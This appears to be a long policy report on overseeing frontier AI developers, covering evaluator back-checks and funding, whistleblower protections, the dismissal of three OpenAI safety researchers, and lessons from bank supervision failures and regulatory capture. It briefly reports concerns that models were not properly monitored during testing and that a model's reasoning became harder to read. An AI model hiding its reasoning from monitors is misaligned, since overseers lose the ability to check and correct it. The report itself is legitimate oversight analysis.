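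Back-checks may still be the easiest part to borrow. CAISI, or another government body, could repeat a random fifth of each evaluator's tests with the same access. If an evaluator had watered down five results, there would be about a two in three chance that at least one would be rechecked. This would take far fewer officials than running every test. But the developer would have to let the second team in, and only a law could guarantee that.

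### Money from a common fund

In August 2026, METR announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, CNBC reports. That is about seven times CAISSI's annual budget, although donors may spread it over several years. METR still has fewer than 50 employees, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it is struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. If METR placed six people at each of six developers, it would have fewer than 14 left for its other work.

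Donations let METR operate without payment from developers, but donors can lose interest, and most evaluators have less funding. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading developer pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. In 2025, they estimated this at $10 million to $50 million per company. Six companies would contribute $60 million to $300 million in total. The low end would nearly cover the $72 million estimated earlier for six full teams of examiners with support staff.

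The fund, rather than the developer, would choose and pay the evaluators, much as in Gujarat. Koivula and Tlaie propose having an independent nonprofit run the fund and rotating evaluators after a set period so that none grows too close to one company. But when a team that has spent a year learning how a developer works rotates out, it takes much of that knowledge with it.

Under one proposal, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, could provide the first money for an evaluation fund and convene its founding members. This would be quick, but it would give the developers a strong influence over who runs the fund and which groups qualify as evaluators. The developers could also stop contributing if they disliked the results, which a compulsory government fee would prevent.

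A fund also could not force a developer to give evaluators access. If it sent an evaluator whom a developer considered hostile, the developer could limit the evaluator to four days instead of twenty, or to a list of approved staff. In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging developers to admit several groups at once, with full editorial control and the same access as the developers' own safety staff. Admitting several groups would make it harder for a developer to punish one for a harsh report, since the others could report that it had lost its access, but the developer would still decide whether to admit any of them.

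## Employees who report to regulators and evaluators

A developer that answers a regulator's questions, or lets evaluators into its offices, still largely decides which documents they see. Its employees know what it left out. On October 29, 2026, Representative Greg Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to OpenAI about a reply the company had sent him in August. Everything in that reply may have been true, but the lawmakers objected that it left out an important warning, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees had told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The lawmakers, citing The New York Times, say the executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

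California's attorney general alleges in his November lawsuit that nobody knows the true extent of OpenAI's violations because the company has not been open about them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

An employee can also tell an examiner which claim to check. A random check can easily miss a single false claim, but an examiner with this tip will probably find it at once.

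The prospect of such a report may also deter lying. In the earlier example of a developer facing a $600 million fine, lying became unprofitable once the chance of detection rose above one in six. Suppose ten employees know the claim is false, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, which is just enough to make lying unprofitable. If the company frightens its staff and each person's chance falls to 1%, the combined chance drops below 10% and lying is profitable again. Real colleagues influence one another, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

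### From an engineer's notes to an examiner's request

Suppose an engineer at an AI company can report to a supervisor with standing access. She reads in a new system card that the company's model solved only 5 of 100 hacking tasks. She remembers that in March her team ran and then abandoned a different set of 100 tasks, of which the model solved 60. She suspects the company dropped that test because the result would have triggered stricter safeguards.

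She writes down what she knows first-hand, including the name of the test, the week it ran, where the logs are and who discussed the results. She does not copy the logs, because officials can demand them and taking a copy would give the company a reason to dismiss her. She also consults her own lawyer. AIWI, a support group for AI whistleblowers, recommends getting legal advice before escalating a serious concern.

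She then sends the report from her home computer through the regulator's encrypted website. The site gives her a private inbox, so officials can ask her questions without learning her name. An intake officer who has no dealings with the company reads the report and works out that only four people could have written it, because no one else knew about the March test.

The examiner therefore requests every hacking test run on any version of the model since January, including unfinished ones, along with the computing records. Asking for "the abandoned test from March" would give the company a list of four suspects, while perhaps sixty employees could have prompted the broader request. That request will look even more routine if the examiner sends other developers the same one or makes similar requests every few months.

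If the March test arrives with the other files, the examiner can ask in an ordinary meeting why the team abandoned it. If it is missing, the computing records may show a job that the company failed to list. The examiner can base a finding on these records without mentioning the engineer. The company may still guess that somebody talked, but standing access makes the tip much easier to hide, because an agency that seldom asks for anything draws attention to whatever it requests.

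For now, an engineer in San Francisco can contact the California attorney general's whistleblower hotline. The EU's AI Office has had an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. The office could follow up a report by requesting documents under Article 91.

### Whom the laws protect

Four sets of rules matter most for AI employees. One of them, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, is still a bill.

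| Law | Who has protection | Reports that count | Is lawful but dangerous conduct enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Mainly staff who assess or manage the most serious risks | Catastrophic dangers and violations of the act | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, former employees, contractors, job applicants and others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Only if the conduct defeats the purpose of the rules |
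| US securities law | Employees of listed companies; people who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Suspected securities violations, such as misleading investors | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, security weaknesses and neglected dangers | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific |

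SB 53 is unusual because it protects some employees who report legal conduct that they believe poses a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1107*). Employees need reasonable cause for their belief but do not have to prove the danger.

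The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that all employees are protected when they report a violation of the act, but only "covered employees" are protected when the developer has broken no law. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition is ambiguous, but a network engineer who happens to discover a dangerous model may not qualify. Contractors don't qualify, because legislators removed them from the bill, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

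Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, they must update the employee who made the report every month and share reports with directors and senior officers every quarter, except any director or officer whom a report accuses. An employee who successfully sues over retaliation can recover attorney's fees.

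The most important gap is that the law does not list outside evaluators among those who can receive a report. Its text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lists the attorney general, federal authorities, and the employee's superiors and colleagues with authority to investigate. OpenAI (2026) draws a similar line in its Raising Concerns Policy. Staff may always report to an outside authority without notifying the company, but unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved channels count as misconduct. An engineer could therefore lose her job for telling METR something she could safely tell the attorney general, even though METR has people inside the company and the attorney general does not.

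European law covers more kinds of people. The Whistleblower Directive has applied to reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026. It protects disclosure to the press or campaign groups only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. Ignoring a serious risk may breach the AI Act, so whether dangerous conduct is also illegal matters less than in the United States. But a researcher who works in San Francisco under a Californian contract would probably struggle to use European law to get her job back.

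US securities law can protect employees who report a danger if their company has misled investors about it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report fraud, even if they report it only to a manager, while the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who go to the SEC. A developer might be committing fraud if it told investors its safeguards worked, knowing they had failed, but not if it described the danger honestly. The SEC also forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting it, which matters because the AI industry has a history of restrictive contracts. In a 2024 letter to Sam Altman, the Democratic lawmakers Warren and Trahan complained that departing OpenAI employees stood to lose all their vested shares if they ever criticised the company. OpenAI had by then said it would not enforce those terms.

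The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill several of these gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees who tell federal agencies, Congress or a superior about a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if fewer than 50 lives are at risk. Employees could not sign these rights away. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

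Congress could also weaken the existing protections by accident. Wiblin points out in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic's October draft bill would have barred states from requiring developers to publish safety plans or report incidents. If a federal law cancelled those duties in California, employees would have fewer violations to report, and many are protected only when they report a violation.

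### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang helped lead a programme that prepared formal arguments for the safety of OpenAI's models.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of what led to the dismissals. On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. Balesni says its investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outsiders who had examined the Hugging Face attack, as the suspected leaker. Security staff asked the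 three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Greenblatt. OpenAI dismissed all three employees about a week later.

Korbak says the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He had shared with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping the models' reasoning readable, and says he had OpenAI's permission to discuss it and removed company secrets first. Wang says the company blamed her for opening an executive's email. She had asked the IT department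 to remove her access to the inbox and, by her account, reported the mistake within minutes. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It also says that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company's research leaders deny ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, in a statement published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI has not published its evidence and says it generally keeps employment matters private.

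Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has good reason to investigate a leak about its most secret designs, and disappearing messages make that harder. But Korbak, Wang and Balesni say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI was still writing its rules for working with investigators during the Hugging Face inquiry. If so, Korbak had to guess what he could tell the investigators he was supposed to help.

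In their letter, published on October 8, they asked OpenAI to set clear rules for contact with outside safety groups and to keep its promise to embed evaluators. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. In a letter three weeks later, Casar asked what the researchers had shared and with whom, whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and whether Altman would promise not to fire staff who share safety information. He requested answers by November 13. OpenAI's November agreements with outside evaluators included one with METR, so the researchers' fear of losing that collaboration did not come true. According to thezvi, all three still regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-like access.

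Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the claim is plausible even if OpenAI acted fairly, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't be sure how to avoid it. Anthropic's rule for its staff is clearer because it names the categories of information they may not share with METR, such as the design of its models. METR has also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. These would help nervous employees, though a manager could still find out who attended.

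### How much insiders reveal

The best-known evidence comes from research on corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). But no single group exposed most of the frauds, so employees cannot replace examiners.

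Of the employees who made reports and whose names became public, 82% lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result.

Financial rewards appear to encourage employees to report fraud. A US law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money it recovers, and this applies to much of healthcare because the government pays so many medical bills. Employees revealed 41% of the healthcare frauds in the study but only 14% of those in other industries. Healthcare may differ in other ways, and nobody can count the frauds that stayed secret. AI employees also have a harder task than accountants, because an inadequate safety test is harder to recognise than a false invoice.

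The SEC has run its own reward programme since 2011. When it collects more than $1 million in penalties in a case, it pays informants 10% to 30% of the money. By September 2024, it had paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people. The payments show that informants contributed to very large cases, but not how many of those cases the SEC would have missed without them.

The same formula would work badly under SB 53. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which does not exceed the SEC's threshold, so an employee who reported a single violation would receive nothing. Without the threshold, the reward would be at most $300,000, probably less than many AI researchers would lose by damaging their careers. Under the EU's AI Act, a share of a $600 million fine would be worth at least $60 million, but the Act offers no rewards. The formula would also pay nothing for the most valuable kind of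 report, a warning that lets officials prevent harm before there is a violation to fine. A fixed payment for useful information would suit AI better, although officials would have to decide what was useful.

### Leaks, bad tips and candour

Developers have reason to worry about insiders. In October 2026, the Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, whom it accuses of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room, according to UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*. A reporting channel that invited people to upload model designs would help spies. Officials can reduce this risk by telling employees to describe where the evidence is rather than send it, and by limiting who may read the reports. Silencing staff would also weaken security. The same article describes employees warning OpenAI's managers and board about weak internal security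 before ChatGPT's launch in 2022.

Some reports will be wrong, and some will come from people who hold a grudge or want a reward. In the 2024 financial year, the SEC received about 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people. Sorting through tips is a nuisance, but it takes less work than searching a company without any. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found no sign that rewards led to more frivolous lawsuits. An examiner can also check a tip against the company's records before accusing anyone. Officials can also dismiss true reports, as they did with early warnings about the German payments company Wirecard.

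The objection about candour is harder to dismiss. Engineers who think a colleague might report them could stop writing down doubts or leave known critics out of meetings, and examiners would find less in the files. But protecting employees who report to outsiders does not seem to stop them from raising concerns internally. The SEC has said in several annual reports that more than three quarters of the insiders it rewarded had first raised the problem at work. That figure leaves out everyone whose employer fixed the problem, so it does not show how often internal reports succeed. The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring also went to their executives first.

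## Failures of supervision at Silicon Valley Bank, Wirecard and the New York Fed

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve already knew of problems there and had 31 open findings against it. At the German payments company Wirecard, an insider warned the press, and the financial regulator filed a criminal complaint against the journalists who published the story. At the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, an examiner secretly recorded meetings in which she believed her colleagues were too gentle with Goldman Sachs. Critics often cite all three cases as failures of supervision, but the process broke down at different points between monitoring a company and acting on its problems, and not every breakdown is evidence of regulatory capture.

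### What examiners knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Deposits from these customers rose rapidly during the technology boom, and the bank's assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review of the failure. Federal deposit insurance normally covers up to $250,000. Tarullo notes that 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry. Uninsured customers have the most reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble, and these customers were closely connected to one another.

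The bank put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds. These are safe if the owner can wait for repayment, but they lose value when interest rates rise, because newer bonds pay more. Rates rose steeply in 2022. By the end of that year the bank had over $15 billion in unrealised losses on bonds it meant to keep, equal to 89% of its highest-quality capital, according to *Preliminary Review of Agency Actions Related to March 2023 Bank Failures* (2023) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The rules let a bank of this size leave such losses out of its capital ratio until it sold the bonds, so the ratio still looked healthy.

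GAO found that examiners had recorded concerns about Silicon Valley Bank's concentrated deposits as early as 2018. In 2020, 2021 and 2022 examiners also described weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk, but they did not issue a finding about them until November 2022. From 2017 to 2021 they rated the bank satisfactory overall every year and gave its liquidity the top grade.

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors do not seem to have understood how serious the dangers were. Tarullo sees no sign in the published documents that they grasped what the Fed's own rate increases were doing to the bank's bonds. The Fed's inspector general thought they took comfort from the bonds' low risk of default. The supervisors also paid much more attention to the bank's procedures for managing its cash than to how much cash it could raise. When the bank's own models gave bad results, managers changed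 the models' assumptions. Tarullo finds it hard to imagine a clearer warning, but the supervisors did not respond quickly or firmly.

### From findings to a draft memorandum

The Fed supervises banks more closely once they pass $100 billion in assets, which Silicon Valley Bank did in early 2021. The threshold was $50 billion until 2018, and the Fed estimates that raising it delayed closer supervision of the bank by at least three years. Nobody had planned the handover to a new supervisory team. The old team stayed until July 2021 to finish its annual ratings, while the new one was still recruiting.

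In November 2021 the new team issued six findings about liquidity, two of them urgent. It also considered rating the bank's governance deficient that autumn, but officials in San Francisco and Washington decided they did not yet have enough evidence, partly because the previous team had called the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. They downgraded the bank in August 2022, after a further examination found serious weaknesses in its board, risk management programme and internal auditors.

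A deficient rating normally leads to a memorandum of understanding. The supervisors planned one soon after the downgrade, but it was still a draft when the bank failed nearly seven months later. Several offices had to agree on the text, and some officials wanted to see whether upcoming examinations would add to it. By December 2022 the team had 15 full-time members, more than the New York Fed's average team had in 2014, so understaffing does little to explain the delay in those last months.

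On December 1, 2022, the team sent senior officials a memo about how the bank would cope with a recession. It identified liquidity as the greatest weakness and reported that clients had already withdrawn a net $49 billion that year. It also warned that the bank might have to sell its bonds at a loss to repay depositors, but treated this as a longer-term problem.

That problem arrived 14 weeks later. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold about $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. Together, these withdrawals would have equaled about 80% of the bank's deposits at the end of 2022. California's regulator closed the bank on March 10.

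The bank then had 31 open findings, 12 of them graded urgent. Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight* reports that similar banks had about a third as many open findings. Only seven of the 31 dealt directly with liquidity or interest rates, the risks that destroyed the bank, while 13 dealt with computer systems and data security, so the total makes the supervisors look better informed than they were. This fits Tarullo's complaint that examiners can work diligently through a list of priorities and miss what matters most.

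The six liquidity findings had been open for 16 months, about as long as the New York Fed had typically taken to close a non-urgent finding. The San Francisco team was therefore working at a normal pace for the Fed, but that pace was far too slow for a run that lasted two days.

Staff at the Fed's headquarters did not notice a problem with the supervision either. They grade the regional reserve banks every year, and in 2022 they rated San Francisco's supervision of large banks "Strong". They had also taken part in decisions about Silicon Valley Bank, so they were partly grading their own work.

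### Management, the law or the culture

In a letter published with the Federal Reserve's (2023) review on April 28, Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, called Silicon Valley Bank's failure a "textbook case of mismanagement". That judgment is not very controversial. The bank had no chief risk officer for most of its last year, and it gave up contracts that would have protected it against rising rates. The Fed inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023) also blames managers who pursued growth without adequate controls.

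Supervisors did not compensate for bad management at Silicon Valley Bank. The Fed's reviewers partly blamed a 2018 law that loosened the rules for midsize banks, and the way the Fed carried it out. They also describe a change in supervisory culture. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before criticising one. No written policy required this, but the pressure seems to have affected supervision. In 2021, staff told the bank to expect a memorandum of understanding about its information technology, then dropped the idea because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

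Supervisory resources were also tight. Between 2016 and 2022, the banking industry's assets grew by 37%, while the Fed's supervisory staff shrank by 3%. The hours supervisors spent on Silicon Valley Bank fell from 2017 to 2019, even as the bank grew quickly.

In *A Mea Culpa from the Fed*, the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, accepts that managers and supervisors failed but disputes the role of the 2018 law, pointing instead to inflation and the Fed's own interest rate increases. Higher rates caused the losses, but rates rose for every bank and most survived, so the increases explain the timing of the failure better than why Silicon Valley Bank was so exposed. The Fed concedes that stricter rules might not have prevented the failure, though it thinks they would have made the bank more resilient.

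The cultural explanation also deserves some caution. The changes Barr's reviewers criticised mostly took place under his predecessor. None of the reviewers had supervised the bank directly, but the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that they wrote with hindsight and had less than seven weeks. The Fed's culture can't explain the slow response at Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank and whose federal supervisor was the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). GAO found that the FDIC, like the Fed, had identified weaknesses for years, yet did not substantially downgrade Signature until the day before it failed.

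Another reason for the delays, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), is that the Fed's procedures for moving from a finding to an enforcement action were often unclear, so staff may not have known when to escalate. American law requires regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below certain levels. In 2011 GAO recommended that regulators consider adding triggers based on other warning signs. They considered it but never added any. Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital stayed above the minimum, so no trigger required regulators to act quickly.

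Tarullo points out that the shortcomings at the failed banks continued under both Republican and Democratic appointees. Probably the banks' managers created the danger, supervisors understood only part of it, and pressure from above slowed an already slow process. Supervision failed first in judgement and then in action, although the Fed had the legal power to do more.

### Wirecard and its regulator

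Wirecard processed electronic payments for businesses. In September 2018 it joined the DAX, the index of Germany's 30 leading listed companies. Much of its reported profit came from Asia, where it claimed that partner firms handled payments for it and that its share of the proceeds went into trust accounts.

The first failure at Wirecard was a gap in coverage. BaFin, the German financial regulator, supervised the subsidiary Wirecard Bank, but it classified the parent as a technology company and so did not supervise the group as a financial firm. BaFin also had some responsibility for the accounts of listed companies, but a private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, had to examine them first, and it relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

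In January 2019 the Financial Times reported suspicions that staff in Wirecard's Singapore office had forged contracts and falsified accounts. The newspaper's documents came from Pav Gill, a former lawyer in that office who had first tried to have the matter investigated internally. In February BaFin asked the panel to examine Wirecard's accounts. The panel reportedly assigned one employee, and it had not finished its review when Wirecard collapsed 16 months later.

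BaFin moved much faster on another theory, that speculators were using bad publicity to drive down the share price. On February 18 it banned new short positions in Wirecard for two months. (A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price.) BaFin had never done this for a single company, and some investors took the ban as a sign that the authorities trusted Wirecard. In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against two Financial Times journalists and several short sellers for suspected market manipulation. The suspicion had some basis, because German prosecutors had pursued earlier critics who bet against Wirecard. Prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020.

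The accounting firm EY, which approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade, should have caught the fraud. The Financial Times later reported that for three years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly whether it held the large sums Wirecard claimed to have there. EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and its trustee, so Wirecard in effect chose the evidence. The same problem arises, as described earlier, when an AI developer selects the samples. In April 2020 KPMG, which Wirecard had hired for a special audit, reported that it could not verify the payments business in Asia. In June EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts because it could not find proof of €1.9 billion supposedly held at two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said the documents for the deposits were false. Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist, and filed for insolvency on June 25.

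In a review that November, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's market regulators, criticised the panel's examination of the accounts and the way the panel and BaFin divided the work. ESMA also raised concerns about BaFin's independence. BaFin reported to the finance ministry often and in detail, sometimes before it acted, which increased the risk of political influence. It also had weak controls over its employees' shareholdings, and some employees had traded in Wirecard shares. ESMA did not show that the reporting or the shareholdings had changed any decision. Its review covered financial reporting but not the short-selling ban, which ESMA itself had endorsed in 2019.

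### Deference at the New York Fed

After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, the president of the New York Fed, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision. In his 2009 report, which was originally confidential, Beim described an organisation where staff waited for consensus, feared speaking up and deferred too much to banks. One employee told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim advised the New York Fed to hire people who would challenge their colleagues, even if some of them proved disruptive.

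Beim's evidence consists mostly of what employees told him soon after a disaster, when they may have been looking for explanations. But the New York Fed had commissioned the report itself, and its staff had little to gain by calling themselves captured.

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had worked in banking, joined the New York Fed's team at Goldman Sachs in autumn 2011. The Fed dismissed her the following May. By then she had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. In September 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made parts of the recordings public.

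Some of the recordings concern a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander. For a fee, Goldman would temporarily hold some of the shares Santander owned in its Brazilian business, which helped Santander look stronger to European regulators. Michael Silva, who led the Fed's team, described the deal to colleagues as "legal but shady". The supervisors planned to question Goldman about it, but their questions were mild when they met its executives. Afterwards one supervisor suggested reassuring Goldman that the questions were not criticism, so that it would not be discouraged from telling them about such deals.

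That remark is the most useful part of the recordings for anyone designing a supervisor. In the exchange Wills describes, a company earns leniency by being open, but here an official seemed ready to offer leniency to keep the company sharing information, even though nobody had threatened to withhold any.

Segarra also disagreed with her superiors about Goldman's conflicts of interest. She concluded that the company had no firm-wide policy that met the Fed's guidance, and Silva pressed her to change that conclusion. She refused, and the Fed dismissed her soon afterwards.

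The New York Fed categorically rejected the allegations about its integrity and said it had fired Segarra only because of her performance. Goldman said it had a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest. Segarra sued in 2013, but a federal judge dismissed the case in April 2014, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2015. The law she relied on protects bank examiners who report a possible violation of a law or regulation, and the Fed's guidance was neither. No court decided whether her conclusion was right or why she lost her job.

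The recordings are better evidence than memory of how supervisors behaved, but Segarra chose when to record and journalists chose what to broadcast. Senior supervisors also commonly overrule new colleagues, and are sometimes right to do so.

### Not knowing, not acting and siding with the firm

| Case | What supervisors did not know | Where they knew of a problem but did too little | Where they took the firm's side |
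|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | How badly rising rates had weakened it | Noted weaknesses for years; left the memorandum in draft | No clear example |
| Wirecard | That the money in Asia was missing | Left the review of its accounts to an understaffed panel | Short-selling ban; complaint against journalists |
| New York Fed and Goldman | Little, in the Santander deal | Asked mild questions about a deal they distrusted | Disputed: pressure on Segarra to change her conclusion |

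Of these failures, only siding with the firm directly supports a claim of capture. A supervisor who does not know about a danger may lack skill, staff or legal access, and a supervisor who knows but waits may want more proof or fear being overruled. Capture can also cause ignorance and delay, for instance if an industry lobbies to exempt its riskiest business from the law, but the claim then needs separate evidence of the lobbying.

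There is some evidence of this kind for Silicon Valley Bank. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, urged Congress in 2015 to raise the $50 billion threshold, which Congress did in 2018. He also sat on the board of the San Francisco Fed until the day his bank failed. Directors of reserve banks have no role in supervising individual banks, and nothing in the reviews suggests that he influenced the examiners. The lobbying is more relevant, but many other banks wanted the same change. To establish capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, somebody would still have to show that the lobbying plausibly caused the new law and that the law went against the public interest.

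Tarullo thinks simple stories about capture fit some individual supervisors but do not explain supervision's failures very well. He puts more weight on examiners' fear of their own superiors. A bank that learns an examiner has lost support inside the agency may resist or ignore the examiner's later demands, so examiners avoid raising matters on which their bosses might overrule them. The abandoned memorandum of 2021 fits this explanation well. The explanation leaves open whether the bosses themselves were captured, since they may have had good reasons for their policy or may have been responding to the industry.

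Wirecard is the clearest example of a regulator acting on the side of a firm. But BaFin had no team of supervisors watching the whole group, so years of friendly daily contact cannot explain what it did. Distrust of foreign speculators and pride in a rare German technology success are more plausible reasons. The episode probably falls short of the strict definition of capture, because Wirecard deceived BaFin and there is little evidence that it controlled BaFin's decisions, though this made no difference to investors. Keeping supervisors at a distance would not have helped investors, because BaFin knew too little about Wirecard to recognise that the company's critics were right.

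Supervision of Silicon Valley Bank became stricter as it became closer. Supervisors downgraded the bank's governance from satisfactory to deficient about a year after the larger team took over. But the team was new, and might have become more lenient if it had stayed for ten years. Of the three cases, only the New York Fed suggests that closeness itself made supervisors deferential, and the evidence for this comes from interviews and one examiner's recordings.

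### The failures that supervisors prevent

These cases became public because of a bank run, an insolvency and a dismissal. If supervisors persuade a bank to fix its liquidity in time, nothing newsworthy happens, and the finding stays confidential. Tarullo warns that reviews of failed banks therefore do not show how many other banks supervision has saved.

Suppose two agencies each supervise 100 banks that would fail without help. The first agency saves 95 and the second 50. Inspectors general write five reports on the first agency and fifty on the second, and nearly every report describes missed warnings and late action. Someone who reads a single report cannot tell whether the agency saved 95 banks or 50. Even the number of reports is hard to interpret, because the public does not know how many banks were in danger.

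The same problem affects the details in each report. Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity findings had been open for 16 months, which is less damning than it sounds because findings often stay open that long at banks that survive. The supervisors' decision in 2021 to gather more evidence before a downgrade also looks worse now than it could have then. A sign of bad supervision is informative only if it is more common at banks that fail than at banks that survive, and outsiders can rarely check this.

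Weak supervision can stay hidden as well. A lenient team may oversee a bank for twenty years without a disaster because interest rates never move the wrong way. The public heard the conversations about Santander only because Segarra recorded them, and nobody knows whether other teams talked the same way. The visible cases could therefore exaggerate how often supervisors defer to banks, or greatly understate it.

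Studies that compare many banks, such as those by Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser and by Kandrac and Schlusche, avoid much of this problem because they include the banks that survived. Researchers could not repeat them for AI, because six or ten developers would be too few to compare. One public failure might therefore dominate opinion about a supervisor that had quietly prevented several others.

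## How capture happens and how strong the evidence is

Most of the good evidence on capture concerns officials' future jobs in the industry, because economists can measure favouritism better where officials make thousands of similar decisions and many later take such jobs. A scandal at one agency cannot show how often officials favour the firms they oversee. There is much less evidence on the other main channels (a shared outlook, dependence on the firm's information and political pressure), though they may matter just as much for AI.

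### Patent examiners and their future employers

American patent examiners decide whether inventors get patents, and many leave after a few years to join the law firms that file the applications. This gives examiners a reason to please those firms. An examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000 a year, while a patent attorney can start at up to $160,000. The cover page of each official letter names both the examiner and the firm. Supervisors have to approve junior examiners' decisions, but they are busy and usually do so with little scrutiny.

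Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked over a million patent applications to the examiners who handled them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. An examiner who would normally grant 60 out of 100 applications would therefore grant about 68 to 71 out of 100 from a future employer.

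Tabakovic and Wollmann tested an innocent explanation for the favouritism, that examiners admire firms that write good applications and later go to work for them. The patent office assigns applications more or less at random within each technical speciality, so examiners cannot pick out the easy ones. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Examiners who later left also granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms in the same ZIP code as their eventual employer, where they might have hoped to find work. They were more generous to firms near their old universities too, whereas examiners who stayed at the patent office were not. The patents that examiners who left had granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations, which suggests lower quality.

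This is strong evidence that the prospect of a job changed official decisions. It does not show that there were corrupt deals, since an unspoken understanding would produce the same pattern. Tabakovic and Wollmann do not conclude that agencies should stop their staff from moving to industry. The prospect of a better job may attract talented people to the patent office and make them work harder there.

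### Securities lawyers who were tougher

Officials who want a job in industry might also become stricter. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC needs people who know how the SEC builds a case, and an SEC lawyer can show that knowledge by winning large penalties. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) calls this the "human capital" hypothesis and contrasts it with "rent seeking", in which the lawyer goes easy on companies to please a future employer.

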